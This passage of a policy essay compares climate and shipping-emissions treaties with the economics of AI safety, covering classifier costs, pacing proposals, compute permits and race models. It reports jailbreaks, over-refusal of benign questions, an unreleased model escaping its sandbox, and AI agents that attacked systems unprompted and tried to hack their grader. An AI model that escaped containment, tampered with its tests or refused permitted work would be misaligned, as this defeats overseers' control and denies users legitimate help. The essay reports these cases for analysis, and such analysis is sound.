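Free-riding would have been difficult. The IMO's pollution rules apply to any ship that enters a member's port, whatever flag it flies, so a country can't give its ships an advantage by staying out of the rules. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents over 80 per cent of the merchant fleet, had backed a small levy on all emissions. A shipowner loses much less from a charge if competitors all pay it too.

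#### The threats and the vote

The American delegation walked out of the April 2025 talks, and the others approved the framework. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues called the framework a global carbon tax in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* and warned other members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate". By October, American ministers were considering sanctions, higher port fees and a ban on some ships entering American ports. On 17 October, the day the IMO was due to adopt the framework, Saudi Arabia proposed a one-year delay, and the proposal passed.

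| | Backed the framework | Sought to stop, delay or weaken it | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to approve, April 2025 | 63 | 16 | 25 |
| Vote to postpone adoption, October 2025 | 49 | 57 | 21 |
| Speeches, spring 2026 | 55 | 51 | – |

China, India and Panama had voted for the framework in April and now voted for delay. Greece, Cyprus and Japan, which have large fleets, abstained. Some Pacific island states had abstained in April because they thought the framework too weak, but now supported it as better than nothing.

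Neither the climate science nor the text changed much in those six months, but supporting the framework became much riskier for any country that depended on American trade. This is some of the clearest evidence that incentives can change a government's position while the harm stays the same. It differs from the usual free-riding, though, because the United States not only left the cost to other countries but also threatened to punish them for paying it.

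The two votes were also on different questions. Seas At Risk, a campaign group, notes that countries that abstained or voted for delay did not necessarily oppose the framework, and that some were unsure what the procedure meant. Governments may have found it easier to approve a draft in April than to make it law in October. American pressure probably explains a good part of the shift, but not necessarily all of it.

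#### What has happened since

The framework regained some support in 2026. When nearly a hundred delegations spoke at the spring meeting, 55 supported it and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. In IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026), its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, tells members that they had to rebuild trust. By late November states had still not agreed on a text, though most of those that spoke favoured the original design, according to a UCL summary in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

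The members met again from 30 November to 4 December and approved an outline for a new text instead of voting on the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the new text as weaker in several ways. The new text replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two at a later date, and it leaves the size of the cuts open. Companies that miss their target could invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns, so they might profit from missing it. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

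Dominguez argued that forcing a decision would make it harder to work out the detailed rules later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Unlike the climate Convention, the IMO can decide by a two-thirds majority, but it preferred to look for a text the objectors could accept. Tonga complained that this only postponed the main disputes until the next session, in April 2027. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that Tuvalu may go to the International Court of Justice. Large ships last about 25 years, so each year of delay adds vessels that may burn oil into the 2050s.

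### Cheap solar, wind and batteries

Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of the capacity of its electricity grid. Families and factories put them on their roofs because grid power was expensive and unreliable and Chinese panels were cheap, so nobody had to threaten or persuade the country to buy them.

The International Renewable Energy Agency (2025), in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024*, gives world averages for new projects.

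| | 2010 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, per kilowatt-hour | 41.7 cents | 4.3 cents | 90% |
| Onshore wind power, per kilowatt-hour | 11.3 cents | 3.4 cents | 70% |
| Battery storage, per kilowatt-hour of capacity | 2,571 dollars | 192 dollars | 93% |

About nine in ten of the large renewable projects that opened in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant would have. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of solar and wind because it leaves out much of the cost of backup power and new transmission lines. Even so, a government that cares nothing about the climate now has good reason to build solar and wind farms.

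Countries have often built much more than they promised. China had pledged 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030 and passed that in 2024. India pledged that half of its power capacity would be non-fossil by 2030 and got there in 2025. China has now pledged 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar by 2035. It had about 1,400 at the end of 2024, so it needs to add about 200 a year, but it added more than 350 in 2024. It has also pledged to cut its total emissions by only 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035.

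A government may promise less than it expects to build because it can't be sure that costs will keep falling, and it looks bad if it misses a target. It may also expect other countries to demand more at the next negotiation once it has shown how much it can do. So falling costs can change what a country does without changing what it will sign, at least for some years.

#### Stronger treaties or less need for them

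Cheap substitutes can strengthen a treaty or make it unnecessary, depending on their price. When the clean product costs less than the old one, as solar often does for new power stations, companies switch on their own and a treaty adds little. A treaty can require deep cuts if the substitute costs only slightly more, as many HFC replacements did, because nobody saves much by staying out. Sustainable methanol still costs four times as much as fuel oil, which left the shipping framework much more exposed to political pressure.

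Solar and wind haven't removed the need for a climate treaty, because countries also have to stop burning fossil fuels. Running a coal plant that is already paid for can be cheaper than building a new solar farm with storage. In 2024, China added more solar power than in any earlier year, but it also began building about 95 gigawatts of coal power. Where demand for electricity is growing fast, new solar panels may add to the supply without closing any fossil-fuel plants. Cheaper clean energy can also lower the price of coal and oil, which encourages others to burn more. And steel, cement and aviation don't yet have clean alternatives as cheap as solar power is for electricity.

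Climate policy helped lower these prices. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Gregory Nemet (2019) traced them to American research, generous German subsidies and Chinese mass production. German electricity customers paid billions of euros to support panels that produced little power for the money, and the rest of the world got cheaper panels. A simple free-riding model would not have predicted these subsidies. Many Germans supported them because they worried about the climate and nuclear power, so perception mattered at the start, even if a buyer in Pakistan today needs no view about the climate to want solar panels.

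### Studies of many treaties

A few cases can mislead, however well one chooses them. Political scientists have therefore compared larger numbers of countries and treaties.

#### Vulnerability and cost

Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta's *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994) predicted each country's position from how badly the pollution would hurt it and how much cutting the pollution would cost.

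| | Low cost of cuts | High cost of cuts |
|---|---|---|
| High vulnerability | Pusher, which demands strict rules | Intermediate, torn between the two |
| Low vulnerability | Bystander, with little at stake | Dragger, which resists |

They tested this on two agreements, the Montreal Protocol and the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, in which European countries and Canada promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent to reduce acid rain. They used skin cancer rates, for example, as a sign of vulnerability to ozone loss. Countries mostly behaved as predicted. Norway and Sweden, where imported acid rain was killing fish in the lakes, had pushed for sulphur cuts. Britain refused to sign; it burned a lot of coal, and the wind carried much of its pollution away.

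These results support the incentive explanation, but they only partly separate it from the perception explanation. Countries with a lot of skin cancer had more to lose from ozone damage, but their voters were also more likely to know what skin cancer looks like. Acid rain separates the two explanations better, because the British and Norwegian governments could read the same studies.

#### Conflict of interest and uncertainty together

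In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues studied 14 international regimes (sets of rules and the bodies that run them), including the ozone treaty and the International Whaling Commission. They divided many of the regimes into phases because a regime may fail for a decade and then start to work.

The researchers coded how "malign" each problem was. In a benign problem, what is good for each country is also good for the group, as when ships need a common radio frequency. In a malign one, countries gain by acting against the common interest, or the same countries keep losing on every issue. The researchers also coded how good the scientific knowledge was and how well the regime's institutions, leaders and powerful members could deal with the problem. They then assessed how much the regime had changed behaviour and how close it had come to the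 solution experts thought the problem required.

Regimes generally did worse on malign problems, and worst when knowledge was also poor. Countries that want the same thing but don't understand the problem can pay for research together. When countries want different things, one that would lose from a rule can use every gap in the science as a reason to wait. Poor knowledge can also worsen the incentives themselves, as in the chip game, where hiding the threshold gave players a new reason to free-ride.

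But a poor result when conflict and poor knowledge are both present doesn't prove that each makes the other worse. Suppose conflict alone lowers a regime's score by 3 points out of 10 and poor knowledge alone lowers it by 2. Together they would lower it by 5 even if neither affected the other. Only a larger drop would show that they make each other worse. Fourteen regimes, even when split into phases, leave few cases for each combination. The coders also usually knew how each regime had turned out, and a problem that governments have solved may look less malign in hindsight. The finding is plausible and agrees with the experiments, but I trust its direction more than its size.

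Climate change was both malign and poorly understood in 1990, yet better science did not bring stronger treaties. Either the conflict of interest was enough to keep the treaties weak, or governments still lack the knowledge that matters most, such as where the thresholds are and how much damage each country will suffer.

#### Enforcement

In the largest of these studies, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies that had measured what treaties achieved. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed likely to make such treaties work better.

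Trade treaties are easier to enforce than climate treaties because a country can close its market to a violator and leave it open to everyone else, but it can't withhold a stable climate from one country. Members of the ozone treaty can't withhold the ozone layer's protection from one country either, so the treaty uses trade bans to enforce it.

Treaties with penalties may succeed partly because governments accept penalties most readily in treaties they already intend to keep. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) found a related problem with the Helsinki Protocol. Its members had cut their sulphur emissions a great deal, but the protocol had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for the kinds of countries that had joined. Adding penalties to a treaty may therefore drive members away instead of making them comply. The shipping framework had charges that could be collected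 in ports, and its opponents fought it much harder than they have ever needed to fight a pledge under the Paris Agreement.

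## What AI safety costs: closer to emissions cuts or to cheap substitution

The term "AI safety" covers work that costs very different amounts. A company can add safeguards to a model it already has, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas. It can do more research, testing and security work before releasing a model. Or it can slow down and build more capable models later. Each has a safety cost, which is the money, performance, time or lead that a developer or state gives up to make AI safer. The cost of a good filter has fallen so far that using one now resembles replacing CFCs in spray cans. Slowing down is closer to cutting emissions in the 1990s, when countries had no cheap replacement for coal.

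### Safeguards on a model that already exists

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns some dangerous information from its training data. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get round the refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested adding classifiers, smaller AI models that read each conversation and stop it if it turns to subjects such as chemical or biological weapons. Running them took 23.7 per cent more computing, so a data centre that could serve 1,000 customers without classifiers could serve about 808 with them. The classifiers also blocked an extra 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

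Anthropic reduced both the extra computing and the share of conversations flagged within a year. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a simple check on every conversation and a more computationally demanding one only on those that look suspicious. The first check adds almost no computing because it reuses calculations the main model makes while writing its answer. The whole system needs about a fortieth of the computing of a version that puts every conversation through a large classifier. That version needed about one and a half times the computing of the 2025 system, so the new one should add roughly 1 per cent to the computing needed to run a model, though this is only approximate because the systems protected different models. The new system flags one conversation in 2,000. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, and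 none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight of their target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

Anthropic had a strong reason to make its classifiers cheaper. Its safety policy requires extra protection once a model might help people build such weapons, and in May 2025 the company applied that protection to a model on general sale for the first time. The costs fell once Anthropic had to pay them every day. The aerosol ban of 1978 similarly gave American chemical firms a reason to look for alternatives to CFCs.

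At 1 per cent, a developer may gain from the safeguard even if no competitor uses one, because a single attack aided by its model could cost it far more in lawsuits and lost customers. In the treaty models, this is the case where *c* is less than *b* and countries need no treaty. It doesn't hold for every developer. Some companies let people download their models, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the classifiers out. To use this safeguard, such a company would have to change its business and keep its model on its own computers.

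#### Performance lost in training

Training a model to be safe can make it worse at other things, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, so a model whose score falls from 80 to 76 has a safety tax of 4 points.

Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid this tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that "inevitably" follows from safety training. It cites Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples and found that greater safety came with a greater loss of general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews broader evidence and warns against assuming that the loss is unavoidable, because the studies measure different things.

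The safety tax seems to depend a good deal on method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one technique that protects the parts of a model most important for reasoning while the rest undergoes safety training. Another study it cites got a better trade-off by using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added artificial text to a model's ordinary training material, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. They expect developers to adopt safety methods more readily when the methods reduce performance only slightly and fit into existing training, which the incentive explanation would also predict.

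Some models also refuse questions they could safely answer. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about the cultures of 16 countries. Those trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of the benign ones. The gap between these rates didn't reliably change with model size, but in two model families it widened at each later stage of training. So the refusals seem to come from choices developers make in training, and other choices might reduce them. For someone studying religion or politics in those countries, these refusals are a much larger nuisance than a filter that interrupts one ordinary conversation in 2,000.

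### Research, testing and security before release

AI companies publish less about what they spend on safety research and testing than about the cost of their filters. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his company, Anthropic, has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, a phrase that could mean a tenth or a half. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

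Testing also takes time. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes had only days with a new model because the company was rushing to stay ahead of its competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may well be true, but a company is unlikely to work at saving those months unless it thinks delay is expensive.

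Too little security can also be expensive. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed-off computer system meant to contain it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (The Korea Herald, 2026) covered a second pause in late September. OpenAI later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Better containment might have prevented the escapes and the pauses. If so, part of the cost of the pauses came from spending too little on security earlier.

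Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. It made this promise without waiting for its competitors, which suggests that it doesn't expect the cost to be ruinous. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, still wants governments to make other leading developers do the same.

#### Whether safety work pays for itself

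Amodei hopes to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". If customers prefer reliable models, a company can spend money on safety and earn it back, and its competitors will have to follow.

Some safety work also makes models more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The training also reduced some harmful output. Developers can get both benefits from fixing the exercises that models practise on. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of these training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If a flaw lets a model pass a programming exercise by tampering with the test, the model may learn to cheat, which is dangerous, and it will also write bad code, which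 customers notice.

But customers mostly pay for safety that protects them. A business will pay more for a coding assistant that doesn't delete its files, but it gains almost nothing from the assistant's refusal to help a stranger make a virus. That refusal benefits the stranger's potential victims, who aren't the ones buying the assistant. Protecting them is a public good, so companies have an incentive to provide too little of it.

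OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits this. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, a few weeks after the first training pause, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its 200-dollar ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its GPT-6 Astra model was so high. Customers hadn't left after an alarming safety failure. It involved an unreleased model, so they may have seen little danger to themselves, which is why it is hard to rely on customers to reward safety.

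### What slowing down would cost

The computing a filter uses is fairly easy to measure. The cost of a slowdown is much harder to estimate, because the company gives up income from a model that doesn't exist yet. That cost also depends on what competitors do. Suppose a three-month pause costs a company $1 billion in postponed sales and another $3 billion because customers move to a rival that keeps going. If both companies pause, each loses only the $1 billion. The other $3 billion is a rivalry gain, the advantage a company or state gets by continuing while its competitor holds back.

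In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. An essay on AI and climate policy in the magazine Resources similarly argues that, without federal rules, no AI company has an incentive to slow down. Governments also worry that a state that holds back may fall behind a rival militarily.

Everyone else would also lose something, because the benefits of better AI would arrive later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, argues that such benefits make restraint much harder to argue for than emissions cuts were, since "nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer". That understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which heated homes and made the fertiliser that feeds billions of people.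 But people already had those benefits by the time of the climate treaties, while most of the benefits of AI are still to come.

Even so, the harm from a short delay may be small compared with what is at stake. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean more than 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would therefore save lives on average if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The threshold is higher for someone who expects AI to add decades to healthy life, and far lower for someone who counts future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, from a utilitarian point of view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point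 would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

This depends on whether the delay would make AI safer. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of stronger models from models that weak. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody has good evidence for or against a number like 0.4 percentage points.

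This kind of calculation also counts costs and benefits for the whole world. A company that paused alone would pay the $4 billion in the earlier example but receive almost none of the value of the lives it might save. A country deciding whether to cut emissions is in a similar position.

### The companies' proposals to pace development

In the autumn of 2026, the leading American AI companies began to discuss slowing down together. Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed that companies accept outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance, and that governments then seek a global agreement. This "pacing" would slow development without stopping it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI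 and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. They argued that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, and that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement to do so. No court has yet decided whether there was an agreement, but if the plaintiffs' view of the law is right, companies may slow down only on their own, which costs them most. The CFC producers didn't face this problem, because governments made the agreement for them.

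Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law to cover some safety talks, while Altman thought the work could begin without one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and wondered why the companies wanted rules that would bankrupt them if strongly enforced. One possible reason is that a limit on everyone would keep today's leaders ahead, much as DuPont came to support controls on CFCs when it expected to profit from them.

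#### A limit based on prediction

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier.

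Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, developers have it attempt tasks such as writing code and reward good results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice between eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so a limit on perplexity would forbid training a model whose score fell below some number. Pretraining loss, the measure Anthropic uses, expresses the same thing on a different scale.

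Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three problems with using pretraining loss as a limit. One is that it misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but Anthropic scores GPT-4o's overall ability at 127 and o1's at 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

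Companies could also cheat by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. This shift resembles leakage, except that the restricted activity moves to another stage of training instead of another country. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants to know how much AI contributes to building new models and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

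*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of cheating on a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

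Larsen and colleagues worry more that a limit would delay progress without preventing it. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit kept companies from using them. If a company then broke the limit, or governments lifted it, AI could quickly improve to nearly the level it would have reached without the limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues say that nearly every proposal for slowing AI has a version of this problem. They still support a limit on perplexity, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare and companies could improve the rule later. They would like the limit to cover research on training methods too.

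OpenAI's proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke it. In Pachocki's version, each company would adopt the limits for itself. At this stage the scheme looks a lot like the Paris Agreement, with voluntary commitments, no penalties, and a numerical target that companies can meet without achieving its purpose.

#### Making companies pay for computing

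Tradable permits are another way to slow companies down. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes permits for the computing used in the largest training runs, modeled on Europe's trading system for carbon dioxide. A regulator would cap the total, companies could trade permits, and a company with better safeguards would need fewer of them. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computing. A developer with strong safeguards might need 80 permits and one with weak safeguards 150, so strong safeguards would save the price of 70 permits.

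This would give companies a selfish reason to invest in safety, and regulators can measure computing more easily than intelligence. But as Christoph admits, "compute is not harm". A ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, while two training runs of the same size can produce models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Companies could also split a large run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold. Someone still has to judge which safeguards are good enough to earn the discount.

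### Is there a substitute for dangerous AI?

The chemicals that replaced CFCs kept food cold at a similar cost, so people hardly noticed the change. A substitute for dangerous AI would have to be about as capable as the most advanced models, cost about as much, and come with convincing evidence that it is safe. Companies could then switch to it without slowing down or losing customers to competitors.

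A model with Anthropic's classifiers is close to a cheap substitute for one without them, because it does the same job for nearly every customer at nearly the same cost. But the classifiers address only a narrow danger, people misusing a model, and do nothing about a model that pursues aims of its own. HFCs had a similar limitation, since they spared the ozone layer but warmed the planet.

No known method produces a system that is as capable as the best models and demonstrably under human control. Experts disagree about how far off such a method is. Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two imply that researchers could get a good part of the way there fairly soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that nobody is close and that the world should stop trying to build superintelligence. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to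 Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's view that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares its makers' aims, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If they are right, there may be no controllable substitute for the most powerful systems, however good alignment research becomes.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has proposed building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals and take no actions. It might be much safer, and it could answer many scientific questions. But companies increasingly sell AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and a system that only gives answers can't replace one that books flights or repairs software. Unless it could do those jobs too, many customers would see switching to it as a sacrifice.

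Showing that a system is safe may be as hard as building it. Chemists knew that HFCs couldn't destroy ozone the way CFCs do, because HFCs contain no chlorine. AI testers can observe how a model behaves in their tests, but they have no comparable reason to be sure how it will behave elsewhere. A good test score is also weak evidence of safety if the model might have tampered with the test. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a group of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the grader evaluating them.

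The present lack of a substitute doesn't prove that none is possible. Companies that made CFCs called the alternatives unworkable until regulation looked likely, and the cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell quickly once the company had to use them. Firm rules might speed up the search for safer AI in the same way. But DuPont already knew of a good substitute and mainly needed a reason to manufacture it. AI developers would still have to discover theirs, and rules can't guarantee that they will.

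The table pairs each kind of safety work with the climate or ozone measure it most resembles.

| | Cost | Is there a substitute? | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards added to a model | About 1% more computing for the best filter against misuse; some loss of performance from safety training | Yes, for the misuse that the filter covers | Replacing CFCs in spray cans |
| Research, testing and security | Staff, computing, and days to months of delay | In part, where the work also makes a better product | Destroying HFC-23, which is fairly cheap but gives a factory nothing to sell |
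| Slowing or capping capability | Later benefits for everyone, and lost customers for a company that slows down alone | None known | Burning less coal before solar power was cheap |

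## Who would bear the harm from AI, and how many must agree

Besides the cost of safety, a government has to consider how much of the harm from AI would fall on its own people, and whether holding back would achieve anything if other countries carried on. On both points, the prospects for an agreement look better for AI than for climate change. But a country that presses on with AI alone may gain power over its rival, a problem that climate change mostly doesn't have.

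### Few developers, at least for now

Nearly every country emits greenhouse gases, but a handful of companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable AI models. Each government can bind its own companies by law, so an agreement to limit advanced AI might need only those two governments to sign. In the simple treaty model with steadily rising costs, at most three countries stay in the treaty. Three is far too few when 100 countries share a problem, but it could be enough when only two or three do.

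The table applies that model to restraint in AI instead of abatement, with *b* and *c* both equal to 1.

| States that build advanced AI | Total restraint without a treaty | With the largest stable treaty | With full cooperation | Share of the gap the treaty closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 100 | 7% |
| 100 | 100 | 106 | 10,000 | 0.06% |

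"Full cooperation" here means only that the states building AI take account of each other. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people. They could cooperate fully and still give no weight to the other four-fifths, who would share the danger.

The number of developers may also grow. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expected Chinese models to soon match American ones that had found security flaws experts had missed for decades. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Once a company has released a model this way, a treaty can't undo the release. But the shortage of advanced chips limits the number of developers, since few countries can make the chips and training the largest models takes tens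 of thousands of them. It is hard to say how long this limit will last, because better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of ability.

### How much of the harm would fall on the developer

If a company lost control of a very capable model and it killed people everywhere, the country where it was built would suffer too. That country would therefore benefit greatly from restraint even if no other country acted. The ozone treaty had the same advantage, because the United States stood to gain over a trillion dollars by controlling CFCs on its own.

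In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated how much a country should pay to avoid such a catastrophe. American policymakers value a life at around 10 million dollars. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than a year of output per head. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones's fuller model gives no weight to future generations, and most scenarios still justified spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, or roughly 300 billion dollars for the United States. Jones estimates that during the pandemic the country in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

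In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They think governments should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because appealing to the interests of all future people would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, and a democratic government can't impose those sacrifices.

This is quite unlike Kyoto, where the estimated benefit to Americans was a small fraction of the cost. But Jones's figures depend on the spending removing the risk. If half of the 1 per cent risk came from models built abroad, and American spending did not reduce that half, the most the spending could be worth would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent of GDP a year. A government might also willingly fund safety research and still refuse to let a rival overtake it.

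Companies have much less at stake than countries do. By Jones's method, a 1 per cent risk of everyone dying costs Americans the equivalent of 34 trillion dollars. A company worth 1 trillion dollars with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything has an expected loss of 10 billion dollars, about 3,400 times less. Its managers presumably value their own lives too, but the company's accounts will not include that value.

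A country also gains less from acting alone when the danger is misuse. Someone could use an American model to attack a hospital in Brazil, and a filter on that model wouldn't help if the attacker could download an equally capable one from elsewhere. Jones gives the example of a designed virus that spreads for weeks before anyone shows symptoms, and suggests that nuclear weapons have been manageable only because they are so rare.

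### What a state gains by racing

A country that free-rides on a climate treaty saves money and may win some business from the members, but it doesn't usually become more powerful than them. With AI, gaining power over rivals could be the main reason to stay out of a treaty. In September 2026 President Trump said he didn't want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

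#### Races in theory

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. If the winner's AI causes no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the losers each get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much they mind a rival winning. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

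Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can let it win and expect *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, overtake, and expect almost *s* − *d*. Overtaking pays when

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*)

or when *s* is more than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore can't afford more safety than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If *e* falls to 0.5, the chance is 60 per cent, and at 0.2 or below both teams can afford to be completely safe.

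Armstrong and colleagues found that the race can become more dangerous when more teams join or when teams know how capable the others are. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to hurry. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, studies the same trade-off between speed and safety in races between states.

In a 2023 essay for Time, the AI researcher Katja Grace objected to comparing AI development to an arms race. A country can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but no country wins if the AI ends up in control. Grace compared developers to people on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They might all get across by walking carefully, but anyone who sprints could drown them all.

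The race model already includes this danger, since a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, yet the teams still cut corners. So whether a team holds back depends on how the risk to itself compares with what it would give up through restraint and what it would gain by beating its rivals, taken together, and not just on whether racing could kill it.

#### An example with two states

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states can each race or hold back. A state that holds back gives up 2 and averts an expected loss of 5 to itself and 5 to the other. If only one state races, it gains 4 and the other loses 4. The table shows state A's result and then state B's, compared with both racing.

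| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | −1, 9 |
| A races | 9, −1 | 0, 0 |

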